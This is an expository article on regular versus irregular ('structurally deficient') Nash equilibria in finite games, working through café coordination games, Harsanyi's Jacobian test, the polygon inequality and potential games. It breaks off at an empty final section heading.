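# Regular and Structurally Deficient Nash Equilibria

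## What is a Nash equilibrium, and why are some called structurally deficient?

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one. In most games, a slight change in the payoffs only moves each equilibrium slightly. In some games, it can eliminate an equilibrium or replace it with several. Game theorists call equilibria that can disappear or be replaced by several in this way irregular or, more recently, structurally deficient. They call the rest regular.

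### A game with three equilibria

A finite game has finitely many players, and each player has a finite list of options, the player's pure strategies. Take two friends, Ann and Ben, who each choose between café A and café B without consulting the other. Both want to meet, but Ann prefers A and Ben prefers B. The payoffs, with Ann's first, are:

| | Ben goes to A | Ben goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes to A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
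| **Ann goes to B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, and its support is the set of pure strategies to which it gives positive probability (older papers use the word "carrier"). Players randomise independently, so the chance of an outcome is the product of the individual probabilities. A player's expected payoff is the average payoff weighted by those chances. With $N$ players, and $\sigma_j(y_j)$ for the probability that player $j$ puts on pure strategy $y_j$, player $i$ expects

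$$U_i(\sigma) = \sum_{y} u_i(y)\,\sigma_1(y_1)\cdots\sigma_N(y_N),$$

where the sum runs over all outcomes $y$ and $u_i(y)$ is the payoff to player $i$ in outcome $y$. If Ann and Ben both toss fair coins, each outcome has chance 1/4 and Ann expects $2/4 + 1/4 = 3/4$.

A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against what the others do. Let $q$ be the probability that Ben goes to A. Ann then expects $2q$ from café A and $1-q$ from café B. Her only best reply is A when $q > 1/3$ and B when $q < 1/3$. At $q = 1/3$, both cafés and every mixture of them are best replies. Let $p$ be the probability that Ann goes to A. Ben expects $p$ from A and $2(1-p)$ from B, so he is indifferent between them at $p = 2/3$.

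In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. The two coin tosses are not an equilibrium, because Ann's best reply to $q = 1/2$ is to always go to A. There are three equilibria: both friends go to A, both go to B, or they mix with $p = 2/3$ and $q = 1/3$, in which case each expects a payoff of only 2/3.

A mixed strategy can be a best reply only if every pure strategy in its support is also a best reply. An equilibrium must therefore satisfy both equations and inequalities. The pure strategies in a player's support must all give the same expected payoff, and no unused pure strategy may give a higher one. Calculus can be used to study the equations.

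### Games as points in a space

The café game has four outcomes with two payoffs each, so it is specified by eight numbers and can be treated as a point in eight-dimensional space. In general, if there are $N$ players and player $i$ has $K_i$ pure strategies, there are $K = K_1 \times \cdots \times K_N$ outcomes with $N$ payoffs each, so the games of that size make up the space $\mathbb{R}^{NK}$. For example, a game with three players who have two pure strategies each has 24 coordinates.

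Two games of the same size are within $\delta$ of each other when no payoff differs by more than $\delta$. A claim holds for every nearby game if there is some $\delta > 0$ such that it holds for every game within $\delta$ of the original.

The literature takes its definition of "almost all games" from John Harsanyi's *Oddness of the Number of Equilibrium Points* (1973). A property holds for almost all games if, for every size of game, the games that lack it form a closed set of measure zero in the payoff space. A set has measure zero if boxes with an arbitrarily small total volume can cover it, as very thin rectangles can cover a line in the plane. Payoffs drawn at random from a distribution with a density fall in such a set with probability zero. For example, the games in which Ann is indifferent between the cafés when Ben goes to B satisfy one linear equation in eight payoffs, so they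 form a seven-dimensional sheet, which has no eight-dimensional volume.

A closed set contains all its limit points. If the exceptional set is closed, every game outside it has a neighbourhood that is also outside it, so a small enough error in the payoffs of such a game never produces an exception. Measure zero alone does not guarantee this, because the games whose payoffs are all rational numbers also have measure zero, yet some of them lie arbitrarily close to every game.

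Whether a set has measure zero depends on the space containing it. Games in which Ann and Ben receive identical payoffs in every outcome form a four-dimensional subspace of the eight-dimensional space of two-by-two games, so a theorem about almost all two-by-two games could fail for every game with identical payoffs.

### When a solution moves smoothly

At the mixed equilibrium of the café game, two equations fix the two probabilities. Write $a$ for Ann's payoff when both friends go to A, which is 2 in the table. Ann is indifferent when $(1+a)q - 1 = 0$, and Ben is indifferent when $3p - 2 = 0$. Raising $a$ from 2 to 2.1 moves $q$ from 0.333 to 0.323 and leaves $p$ where it was. (Ben's probability responds to Ann's payoff because it is Ben's mixing that keeps Ann indifferent.)

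The implicit function theorem is the general result behind this. Suppose $m$ unknowns $x$ satisfy $m$ equations $F(x,u) = 0$ with parameters $u$, where $F$ is continuously differentiable. The Jacobian $D_xF$ is the matrix of first derivatives of $F$ with respect to the unknowns. It is singular when its determinant is zero, which means that $x$ can move in some direction without changing $F$ to first order. Let $x^*$ solve the equations at $u^*$. If the Jacobian is nonsingular there, then for every $u$ close to $u^*$ the equations have exactly one solution $x(u)$ close to $x^*$, and $x(u)$ is continuously differentiable with derivative $-(D_xF)^{-1}D_uF$.

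In the café game the unknowns are $p$ and $q$, and the Jacobian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1+a \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with determinant $-9$ at $a = 2$. The mixed equilibrium is regular, which means that the Jacobian of the equilibrium equations is nonsingular at it. (The official test uses a slightly different system of equations, which also covers equilibria with unused pure strategies.) The consequence for games, as van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, spells it out, is that every game close enough to the original has exactly one equilibrium close to the regular one, and that this equilibrium varies continuously with the payoffs.

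Now suppose café B gets worse, so that the payoffs for meeting there fall from 1 and 2 to $t$ and $2t$, where $t$ shrinks toward 0. The mixed equilibrium becomes $p = 2t/(1+2t)$ and $q = t/(2+t)$, which is roughly 0.17 and 0.05 at $t = 0.1$, and 0.02 and 0.005 at $t = 0.01$. It approaches the pure equilibrium where both friends go to B, and at $t = 0$ the two coincide. Both going to B is still a Nash equilibrium of that game, since a friend who moves alone gets 0 either way. But if $t$ is slightly negative, A is the better choice for each friend whatever the other does, so the equilibrium at B disappears. There are two equilibria near that point when $t$ is slightly positive. If the Jacobian there were nonsingular, the implicit function theorem would give exactly one nearby equilibrium, so the Jacobian must be singular.

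A singular Jacobian removes the theorem's guarantee of good behaviour, but it doesn't prove that anything goes wrong. For example, $x^3$ has zero derivative at $x = 0$, yet the equation $x^3 = u$ has exactly one real solution for every $u$, and that solution moves continuously with $u$ (though with infinite slope at zero).

### How often the Jacobian is singular

Sard's theorem (Arthur Sard, 1942) is used to show that singular cases are rare. Let $\varphi$ be a continuously differentiable map between two spaces of the same dimension. A critical point of $\varphi$ is a point where the Jacobian is singular, and a critical value is the image of a critical point. By Sard's theorem, the critical values form a set of measure zero.

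The theorem concerns critical values, and every point of the domain can be critical. For example, the map that sends $(x,y)$ to $(x,0)$ has a singular Jacobian at every point of the plane, but its values fill only a line. The general result holds for a similar reason. If we cut the domain into small cubes, $\varphi$ flattens each cube near a critical point in at least one direction, so the cube's image fits into a slab whose volume is a small fraction of the cube's. As the cubes shrink, that fraction goes to zero, and so does the total volume of the slabs.

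Applying this to equilibria requires a map whose outputs are games. The economist Gérard Debreu had taken a similar approach in 1970 in a theorem on economies with finitely many equilibria. Harsanyi built such a map for each possible combination of supports, so that every game with an irregular equilibrium on those supports is a critical value. He used these maps to prove that almost all finite games have only regular equilibria.

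### Where the distinction and the phrase come from

Harsanyi introduced regularity in this paper to give a new proof of a known result, not to test the quality of equilibria. Robert Wilson had proved in 1971 that, degenerate cases aside, a finite game has a finite and odd number of equilibria. For his own proof, Harsanyi needed a precise way to identify the degenerate cases. He called an equilibrium regular if a certain Jacobian determinant is nonzero there and irregular otherwise, and he called a game irregular if it has at least one irregular equilibrium.

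Harsanyi's formula compares each of a player's pure strategies with the first one on that player's list, whether or not the player uses the first one. If a player has three pure strategies and plays the third for certain, the equation for the second strategy contains the product of two zero probabilities. All its first derivatives are then zero, so the determinant is zero whatever the payoffs are. Taken literally, the definition therefore counts such an equilibrium as irregular because of the order of the list. Harsanyi avoided this problem in his proofs by renumbering the strategies so that the first was always one in use.

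Eric van Damme later built this into the definition by requiring that the strategy used for comparison belong to the support. This version is now the usual one, and the choice of strategy within the support does not affect the result. In *Regular equilibrium points of n-person games in normal form* (1981), van Damme proved that regular equilibria satisfy several robustness conditions that other theorists had proposed independently. The idea does not depend on one particular formula. Ritzberger (1992), in *The Theory of Normal Form Games from the Differentiable Viewpoint*, derived the same properties from a different system of equations.

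The much newer phrase "structurally deficient" comes from *Regular Potential Games* (Swenson, Murray and Kar, 2017), which applies it to what the older literature calls irregular equilibria. Swenson, Murray and Kar criticise these equilibria for lacking basic robustness and being hard to analyse. The phrase adds no new condition, so these equilibria are still defined by a singular Jacobian.

Both complaints have a close parallel in ordinary calculus, which Swenson and colleagues point out. A critical point of a function is non-degenerate if the matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, is nonsingular there. For a function of one variable, this means that the second derivative is not zero. For example, $x^2$ and $x^4$ both have a minimum at zero. The second derivative of $x^2$ there is 2, and adding a small term $cx$ moves the minimum to $-c/2$ without creating other critical points. The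 second derivative of $x^4$ at zero is 0, and its minimum lacks this robustness, because subtracting $0.02x^2$ turns the single critical point into three, at 0 and $\pm 0.1$, with minima at the outer two.

The difficulty of analysis arises in classifying critical points. If the first derivative is zero and the second is 2, the point is a minimum, whatever the higher-order terms are. But $x^3$, $x^4$ and $-x^4$ all have first and second derivatives equal to zero at the origin, where $x^3$ has an inflection point, $x^4$ a minimum and $-x^4$ a maximum. Telling them apart requires higher derivatives, which can involve heavy algebra when there are many variables.

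The parallel is exact for potential games, in which a single function, the potential, tracks every player's gain from changing strategy. When every pure strategy is in use, an equilibrium of such a game is regular exactly when it is a non-degenerate critical point of the potential. When some pure strategies are unused, the slope of the potential towards them also matters. The café game is a potential game. With Ann's café written first, its potential has the values 2, 1, 0 and 2 at the outcomes AA, AB, BA and BB. Whenever one friend switches cafés, the change in the potential equals that friend's gain. The expected potential under mixing is $3pq - p - 2q + 2$. Its only critical point is at $p = 2/3$, $q = 1/3$, where the Hessian is the same matrix as the Jacobian above, with determinant $-9$.

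## How is an equilibrium tested for regularity?

The mixed equilibrium of the café game was easy to test because both friends use both cafés, so two indifference equations describe it completely. When a player leaves a pure strategy unused, the equilibrium must also satisfy an inequality. Harsanyi's test covers both cases with one system of equations.

### Writing down the equations

The test starts from an equilibrium $\sigma$ that we have already found. For each player $i$, pick one pure strategy $r_i$ in the support as the reference strategy. Write $U_i(k,\sigma_{-i})$ for the payoff that player $i$ expects from pure strategy $k$ when the others play their parts of $\sigma$. The payoff gap of $k$ is the difference between this payoff and the one from the reference strategy:

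$$G_i^k(\sigma) = U_i(k,\sigma_{-i}) - U_i(r_i,\sigma_{-i}).$$

For every pure strategy $k$ other than $r_i$, multiply this gap by the probabilities of both strategies and set the result to zero:

$$F_i^k(\sigma) = \sigma_i(r_i)\,\sigma_i(k)\,G_i^k(\sigma) = 0.$$

Every equilibrium solves these equations, because each strategy $k$ has zero probability or has the same payoff as the reference strategy, which makes its gap zero.

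The unknowns are the probabilities of the non-reference strategies, and each player's reference probability is one minus the sum of that player's other probabilities. A player with $K_i$ pure strategies therefore contributes $K_i - 1$ equations and the same number of unknowns, so the Jacobian is square. The equilibrium is regular if the determinant of this Jacobian is nonzero at $\sigma$.

(Harsanyi kept the reference probabilities as unknowns and added one equation per player, which makes that player's probabilities sum to one. The determinant comes out the same. Subtracting the reference column from the player's other columns leaves a single 1 in the added row, and expanding along that row gives the smaller matrix.)

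To see the test at work, suppose Ann and Ben now agree that café A is better:

| | Ben goes to A | Ben goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes to A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann goes to B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let $p$ and $q$ again be the probabilities that Ann and Ben go to A, and take B as the reference strategy for both. Ann's payoff gap for A is $2q - (1-q) = 3q - 1$, and Ben's is $3p - 1$. The equations are

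$$(1-p)\,p\,(3q-1) = 0, \qquad (1-q)\,q\,(3p-1) = 0.$$

The equations have five solutions, but the game has only three equilibria: both friends go to A, both go to B, or each goes to A with probability 1/3. In the other two, the friends go to different cafés for certain, and either would gain by switching. As Harsanyi noted, every combination of pure strategies solves the system, whether or not it is an equilibrium. Solving the equations therefore doesn't show that $\sigma$ is an equilibrium, which has to be checked separately.

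The Jacobian of the system is

$$\begin{pmatrix} (1-2p)(3q-1) & 3p(1-p) \\ 3q(1-q) & (1-2q)(3p-1) \end{pmatrix}.$$

At $p = q = 1/3$ it becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2/3 \\ 2/3 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with determinant $-4/9$, so the mixed equilibrium is regular. When both friends go to B, the matrix is diagonal with entries $-1$ and $-1$, and its determinant is 1. When both go to A, the entries are $-2$ and $-2$ and the determinant is 4. All three equilibria are regular, so the game is regular too.

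The entry $-1$ is the change in a friend's payoff from leaving the other alone at B, and $-2$ is the change from leaving the other alone at A. At the mixed equilibrium, each $2/3$ is the positive factor $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23$ times 3, the rate at which one friend's payoff gap changes with the other's probability.

### Why the determinant factorises

In every finite game, the equation for a strategy $k$ that player $i$ does not use is a product of three factors, one of which, $\sigma_i(k)$, is zero. By the product rule, every derivative contains that zero factor except the derivative with respect to $\sigma_i(k)$. The row of the Jacobian for $k$ therefore has only one entry that can be nonzero, the diagonal entry $\sigma_i(r_i)\,G_i^k$.

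If player $i$ plays strategy $k$ with positive probability, the factor that equals zero is the gap $G_i^k$. All terms that don't differentiate the gap vanish, so the row consists of the derivatives of $G_i^k$ multiplied by the positive number $\sigma_i(r_i)\,\sigma_i(k)$.

If we list the used strategies before the unused ones, the Jacobian takes the form

$$\begin{pmatrix} A & M \\ 0 & D \end{pmatrix},$$

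where $D$ is diagonal. The block $M$ records how the indifference equations respond to the unused strategies, and it has no effect on the determinant. Expanding along the rows of the unused strategies gives

$$\det DF(\sigma) = c \cdot \prod_{\text{unused } k} G_i^k(\sigma) \cdot \det J(\sigma).$$

Here $c$ is a product of positive probabilities, and $J$ is the Jacobian of the indifference equations. $J$ contains the derivatives of the used strategies' gaps with respect to the used strategies' probabilities.

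At an equilibrium no gap is positive. The determinant is therefore nonzero exactly when two conditions hold:

- every unused strategy has a strictly negative payoff gap, so that no player has an unused best reply;
- the indifference Jacobian $J$ is nonsingular.

Suppose Ann can also stay at home, in which case both friends get 1/2 wherever Ben goes. The mixed equilibrium survives, because it gives Ann 2/3. Staying at home has a payoff gap of $1/2 - 2/3 = -1/6$. With the unknowns in the order Ann's A, Ben's A, Ann's home, the Jacobian is

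$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2/3 & 0 \\ 2/3 & 0 & 2/9 \\ 0 & 0 & -1/9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entry $-1/9$ is the gap $-1/6$ times the reference probability 2/3. The determinant is $(-4/9)(-1/9) = 4/81$, so the equilibrium is still regular. If staying at home gave a payoff of exactly 2/3, the last row would be zero and the equilibrium would fail the test, even though both friends would behave as before.

The factorisation implies that every strict equilibrium is regular. In a strict equilibrium each player's strategy is their only best reply, so all players use pure strategies. There are then no indifference equations, so $\det J$ drops out of the formula (the determinant of an empty matrix is 1), and all the payoff gaps are negative. A pure equilibrium that is not strict has an unused best reply, so at least one payoff gap is zero and the equilibrium is not regular.

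Every regular equilibrium is quasi-strict, meaning that each player plays every pure best reply with positive probability. But a quasi-strict equilibrium need not be regular, because its indifference Jacobian can be singular. In a game where every payoff is 0, for example, any profile that gives every pure strategy positive probability is a quasi-strict equilibrium, but its indifference Jacobian is the zero matrix.

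Harsanyi treated quasi-strictness, which he called quasi-strength, as a separate requirement. His theorem on the number of equilibria assumes that the game is both regular and quasi-strong, although regularity already implies quasi-strictness when the reference strategies lie in the support. In a proof, he mistakenly remarked that crossing out the rows and columns of the unused strategies leaves the determinant unchanged. Crossing them out also removes the payoff gaps from the determinant, and the remaining determinant can be nonzero at an equilibrium with an unused best reply. The mistake does not affect his result that almost all games are regular, because he proved separately that almost all games are quasi-strong.

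Later writers often take the two conditions as the definition. For example, Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026), in *Extreme Equilibria*, call an equilibrium regular if it is quasi-strict and its indifference Jacobian is nonsingular. For two-player games, regularity can also be defined through the linear complementarity problem, a linear system whose variables come in pairs, with at least one variable in each pair equal to zero. In a game, each pair consists of a strategy's probability and the amount by which its payoff falls short of the best. *Regular equilibrium points of bimatrix games* (1987) introduced this definition and showed that it is equivalent to the original.

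### Why the reference strategy must be in use

Harsanyi's original wording allowed the reference strategy to be one the player doesn't use. A strict equilibrium shows the problem with this. Suppose that, given what Ben does in equilibrium, Ann's payoffs from three cafés are 0, 3 and 5, and she goes to the third. With the third café as the reference, the payoff gaps of the other two are $-5$ and $-2$, and Ann's part of the determinant is their product, 10.

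Now take the first café as the reference instead. Let $x_2$ and $x_3$ be the probabilities of the other two cafés and $x_1 = 1 - x_2 - x_3$. Ann's equations are

$$x_1 x_2\,(3-0) = 0, \qquad x_1 x_3\,(5-0) = 0.$$

At the equilibrium, $x_2 = 0$ and $x_3 = 1$, so $x_1$ is also zero. The derivatives with respect to $x_2$ and $x_3$ are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -5 & -5 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is singular, although Ann has a unique best reply and a clear margin of 2 over the next café.

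The same thing happens with any unused reference strategy when the player has at least three strategies. All of that player's equations then contain the zero factor $\sigma_i(r_i)$, so to first order they change only when $\sigma_i(r_i)$ changes. The player's rows are therefore all multiples of one row, and since there are at least two of them, the determinant is zero whatever the payoffs are. A player with two strategies has only one row, so this problem does not arise. For example, in the coordination game, the matrix with B as reference also gives the correct determinant of 4 when both friends go to A.

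We cannot leave out the factor $\sigma_i(r_i)$, which Harsanyi obtained by clearing fractions in a related family of games. Without it, Ann's equation for the third café would be $x_3\,(5-0) = 0$, which is false when $x_3 = 1$. So with an unused reference strategy, the equations either fail at the equilibrium or, if we keep the factor, hold there whatever the payoffs are.

Van Damme's version of the definition avoids this, and the factorisation shows why any strategy in the support can serve as the reference. All strategies in the support have the same payoff at the equilibrium, so the payoff gaps of the unused strategies do not depend on which one we choose. Changing the reference replaces a player's indifference equations with sums and differences of the old ones, which leaves $\det J$ unchanged. Only the positive factor $c$ can change, so the sign of the full determinant stays the same.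 That sign determines the equilibrium's index, a number used in counting equilibria.

Another remedy is to do without a reference strategy. In his handbook survey, van Damme compares each strategy with the player's own expected payoff, following Ritzberger's treatment:

$$f_i^k(\sigma) = \sigma_i(k)\,[\,U_i(k,\sigma_{-i}) - U_i(\sigma)\,].$$

A player's expressions always add up to zero, because $U_i(\sigma)$ is the average of the payoffs $U_i(k,\sigma_{-i})$ weighted by the probabilities. One equation per player is therefore redundant, and it doesn't matter which one we drop. If we drop the first café's equation in Ann's case, her part of the Jacobian is

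$$\begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ -3 & -5 \end{pmatrix},$$

with determinant 10, as it should be.

The eigenvalues of this matrix are $-2$ and $-5$, the payoff gaps of the two cafés Ann does not visit. Van Damme points out that in this version, the payoff gap of every unused strategy is an eigenvalue of the Jacobian. A matrix is singular exactly when it has a zero eigenvalue, so an unused best reply, whose gap is zero, makes the Jacobian singular. At a strict equilibrium, the gaps are all the eigenvalues and none is zero, so the Jacobian is nonsingular.

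### How many strategies can each player mix?

Sometimes the size of the supports alone is enough to show that an equilibrium is not regular. Let $\gamma_i$ be the number of pure strategies in player $i$'s support. At a regular equilibrium, every player $i$ satisfies

$$\gamma_i - 1 \le \sum_{j \ne i} (\gamma_j - 1).$$

Rudov and colleagues trace this inequality to Richard McKelvey and Andrew McLennan (1997), who obtained it as a by-product of a much harder result on the maximum number of equilibria with given supports. Rudov and colleagues give a short proof that uses only the shape of the indifference Jacobian.

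Each of player $i$'s $\gamma_i - 1$ indifference equations gives a row of $J$. The payoffs of player $i$'s pure strategies depend only on the other players' probabilities, so these rows are zero in player $i$'s own columns. Their nonzero entries can appear only in the other players' $\sum_{j\ne i}(\gamma_j - 1)$ columns. If $J$ is nonsingular, these rows are linearly independent, so there cannot be more of them than there are columns where they can be nonzero, which means $\gamma_i - 1 \le \sum_{j\ne i}(\gamma_j - 1)$.

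The inequality can also be understood by counting degrees of freedom. Suppose Ann mixes over three cafés while Ben mixes over two. For Ann to be indifferent among her three cafés, the single number $q$ that describes Ben's mix must satisfy two conditions. One value of $q$ can satisfy both only if Ann's payoffs happen to allow it, and a slight change in one of those payoffs will usually make this impossible.

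Three consequences are easy to apply:

- A regular equilibrium cannot have exactly one player who mixes, since the left side would be at least 1 and the right side 0.
- If exactly two players mix, their supports have the same size.
- With three players, support sizes of 4, 2 and 2 are impossible, because 3 is greater than 1 + 1, while 3, 2 and 2 are allowed.

Rudov and colleagues call this the polygon inequality because it holds exactly when segments of lengths $\gamma_i - 1$ can form a closed polygon (possibly a flat one). With three players it is the triangle inequality. They also cite a result in the opposite direction by V. Kreps (1981): if the supports of a mixed strategy combination satisfy the inequality, some game has that combination as its only equilibrium.

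Satisfying the inequality does not make an equilibrium regular, so we still have to compute the determinant. This is simplest when only two players mix, because each one's indifference equations are linear in the other's probabilities. The indifference Jacobian is then

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & X \\ Y & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are square matrices made up of differences between payoffs. It is nonsingular exactly when both $X$ and $Y$ are, and the equilibrium probabilities do not enter at all.

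Take rock-paper-scissors, in which a win pays 1, a loss $-1$ and a tie 0, and each player uses each option with probability 1/3. With rock as the reference, let $y_P$ and $y_S$ be the opponent's probabilities of paper and scissors. Paper pays $1 - y_P - 2y_S$, rock pays $y_S - y_P$ and scissors pays $2y_P + y_S - 1$. The gaps are $1 - 3y_S$ for paper and $3y_P - 1$ for scissors, so

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -3 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

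with determinant 9. The game is symmetric, so $Y$ is the same matrix. Every option is in use, which leaves no other gaps to check, and the equilibrium is regular.

With three or more players who mix, the entries of $J$ depend on the probabilities as well as the payoffs. If three players mix over two strategies each, let $g_{ij}$ be the rate at which player $i$'s payoff gap changes with player $j$'s probability. This rate generally depends on what the third player does. The determinant is

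$$\det J = g_{12}\,g_{23}\,g_{31} + g_{13}\,g_{32}\,g_{21}.$$

The two products run through the players in opposite directions and can cancel, so the equilibrium can be irregular even if every player's gap responds to both of the others. This cancellation cannot happen when only two players mix over two strategies each, because the determinant is then a single product, $-g_{12}\,g_{21}$.

### The test in potential games

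In a potential game, a single function replaces the players' separate payoffs, and the test uses its first and second derivatives. In the simplest case, all players have identical payoffs and the potential $U$ is their common expected payoff. Since $U$ is linear in each player's own probabilities, its derivative with respect to $\sigma_i(k)$, with the reference probability adjusting to keep the sum at one, is the payoff gap $G_i^k$. The second derivatives of $U$ are therefore the derivatives of the gaps, so the indifference Jacobian is a Hessian of $U$.

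Swenson and colleagues use this to restate regularity in terms of the potential $U$: an equilibrium is regular if and only if it satisfies a first-order and a second-order condition. The first-order condition is that the slope of $U$ towards every unused strategy is nonzero. This slope cannot be positive at an equilibrium, so the condition requires it to be negative, which is the same as quasi-strictness. The second-order condition is that the Hessian of $U$, taken only over the probabilities of strategies in use, is nonsingular. The first-order condition holds automatically if every strategy is in use, and the second-order condition holds automatically if every player uses a pure strategy.

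The coordination game with the option of staying at home has identical payoffs. If $h$ is the probability that Ann stays at home, the potential is

$$U = 2pq + (1-p-h)(1-q) + \tfrac12 h.$$

At $p = q = 1/3$ and $h = 0$, the slopes in $p$ and $q$ are zero and the slope in $h$ is $-1/6$. The Hessian over $p$ and $q$ is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with determinant $-9$. Both conditions hold. The mixed second derivative in $q$ and $h$ is 1, but it plays no part, for the same reason that the block $M$ dropped out of the general determinant.

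The eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which are all zero in the Hessian. A nonsingular Hessian must therefore have both positive and negative eigenvalues, so a regular equilibrium in which players mix is always a saddle point of the potential and never a local maximum. In the example, the eigenvalues are 3 and $-3$. The common payoff rises if both friends shift slightly towards the same café, and falls if they shift slightly in opposite directions.

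The two conditions also apply to weighted potential games, in which player $i$'s gain from any change of strategy is a positive constant $w_i$ times the change in the potential. Each of player $i$'s equations is then $w_i$ times the corresponding equation in the game where every player's payoff is the potential. Multiplying rows by positive constants doesn't change whether the determinant is zero, so an equilibrium is regular in one game exactly when it is regular in the other.

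## What happens to a deficient equilibrium when payoffs change slightly?

An equilibrium is not regular if it has an unused best reply, a singular indifference Jacobian, or both. In potential games, Swenson and colleagues call an equilibrium first-order degenerate if it has an unused best reply, and second-order degenerate if its Hessian over the used strategies is singular. The same terms can be used in other games, with the indifference Jacobian replacing the Hessian.

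The effect of a small payoff change depends on the game and on the direction of the change. An equilibrium is essential if, for every neighbourhood of it, there is some $\varepsilon > 0$ such that every game within $\varepsilon$ of the original has an equilibrium in that neighbourhood. Recent papers, such as *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games* (2026), call such equilibria "payoff-robust". To show that an equilibrium is not essential, it is enough to find one kind of payoff change that, however small, leaves no equilibrium nearby.

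### A corner that a tiny bonus removes

Suppose Ann and Ben each get 1 if they meet at café A and 0 otherwise, because café B is now so bad that meeting there is worth no more than missing each other:

| | Ben goes to A | Ben goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes to A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann goes to B** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both going to A is a strict equilibrium, and both going to B is also an equilibrium. Let $p$ and $q$ again be the probabilities that Ann and Ben go to A. Ann's payoff from A exceeds her payoff from B by $q$, and Ben's does by $p$. Both differences are zero at the corner $p = q = 0$, so A is an unused best reply for each friend. With B as the reference strategy, the equations are $(1-p)\,p\,q = 0$ and $(1-q)\,q\,p = 0$, and every entry of their Jacobian is zero at the corner. Neither friend mixes there, so the deficiency is purely first-order.

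If Ann gets a bonus $\varepsilon > 0$ for going to A when Ben goes to B, her gap for A becomes $q + \varepsilon(1-q)$, which is positive for every $q$. She therefore goes to A whatever Ben does, Ben follows her, and the equilibrium at B disappears, however small the bonus is.

Other changes have other effects. Let $\alpha$ be Ann's payoff from being alone at A and $\beta$ be Ben's, both close to zero:

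| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Equilibria near the corner |
|---|---|---|
| positive | anything | none |
| negative | negative | two: the corner, and a mix with $p = \lvert\beta\rvert/(1+\lvert\beta\rvert)$ and $q = \lvert\alpha\rvert/(1+\lvert\alpha\rvert)$ |
| negative | 0 | a continuum: Ann goes to B, and Ben goes to A with any probability up to $\lvert\alpha\rvert/(1+\lvert\alpha\rvert)$ |

Swapping the friends gives the remaining cases. If each friend loses 0.01 by visiting alone, for example, the corner becomes a strict equilibrium and a mixed equilibrium appears near it at $p = q \approx 0.0099$. So games arbitrarily close to this one can have no equilibria near the corner, two, or infinitely many.

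Making café B slightly worse also removes the corner, as it did in the original café game. *Is having a unique equilibrium robust?* (Viossat, 2009) gives a game with three strategies per player in which a small payoff change can remove one equilibrium and leave the others unchanged. Each player's third strategy guarantees 0, and both players get $\varepsilon$ if they both choose their second. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the game has three equilibria, all pure. If $\varepsilon$ is slightly negative, the equilibrium where both players choose their second strategy disappears, leaving two. If $\varepsilon$ is slightly positive, that equilibrium is strict, and a fourth appears next to it in which each player uses the second strategy with probability $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and the third otherwise.

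Jansen proved in *Regularity and Stability of Equilibrium Points of Bimatrix Games* (1981) that an isolated equilibrium of a two-player game is essential if and only if it is regular. So if such an equilibrium is deficient, there are always arbitrarily small payoff changes that leave the game with no equilibrium near it.

### A line of equilibria

In the next game Ann chooses Top or Bottom, Ben chooses Left or Right, and both receive the same payoff:

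| | Ben plays Left | Ben plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays Top** | $t$ | 0 |
| **Ann plays Bottom** | 1 | $-1$ |

When $t = 0$, both players get 0 if Ann plays Top, whatever Ben does, so every mix is a best reply for him. If Ben plays Left with probability $q$, Top gives Ann 0 and Bottom gives her $2q - 1$, so Top is a best reply for her when $q \le 1/2$. Top together with any $q$ from 0 to 1/2 is therefore an equilibrium. The only other equilibrium is Bottom and Left, which is strict.

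The test fails at every point on this line, but for different reasons. At $q = 0$, Ben plays Right for certain and Left is an unused best reply, so the fault is first-order. For $q$ strictly between 0 and 1/2, no player has an unused best reply, but Ben is the only one who mixes. That cannot happen at a regular equilibrium, so the fault is second-order. At $q = 1/2$, Ben is still the only one who mixes, and Bottom is also an unused best reply for Ann, so both faults are present.

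Swenson and colleagues use the point $q = 1/2$ as their example of first-order degeneracy. They write that the row player chooses the second action there, but they must mean the first, because Ben strictly prefers Left against Bottom and so would not mix.

When Ann plays Top for certain, Ben's gap for Left is exactly $t$. If $t$ is slightly positive, he therefore plays Left, and Ann's best reply to Left is Bottom. The whole line of equilibria disappears, leaving Bottom and Left as the only equilibrium.

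If $t$ is slightly negative, Ben's best reply to Top is Right, and (Top, Right) is a strict equilibrium. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which Ann plays Top with probability $2/(2-t)$ and Ben plays Left with probability $1/(2-t)$. At $t = -0.01$ these probabilities are about 0.995 and 0.498. These two equilibria replace the line, one at each end.

No point on the line is essential. Each end has an equilibrium near it when $t$ is small and negative but not when $t$ is small and positive, and a point between them, such as $q = 1/4$, has none for any small nonzero $t$. The whole line persists only under payoff changes that keep Ben exactly indifferent when Ann plays Top.

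If a method reports one equilibrium per game, the equilibrium it reports must jump somewhere near such a continuum. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives the example of a zero-sum game in which the first of two strategies earns $\varepsilon$ against the second. The only equilibrium strategy is the first when $\varepsilon$ is positive and the second when it is negative, while every strategy is an equilibrium strategy at $\varepsilon = 0$. An arbitrarily small change in the payoffs can therefore switch the reported strategy from one to the other. The paper uses this example to explain why equilibria computed without regularisation (an extra term that smooths the solution) are unstable.

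In two-player games, a singular indifference Jacobian always produces a continuum of equilibria if no player has an unused best reply. The indifference equations are linear, so a small step that leaves them unchanged to first order leaves them unchanged exactly. The strict inequalities for the unused strategies also continue to hold if the step is short enough. With three players, the equations contain products of probabilities, so this argument fails.

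### An isolated point with every strategy in use

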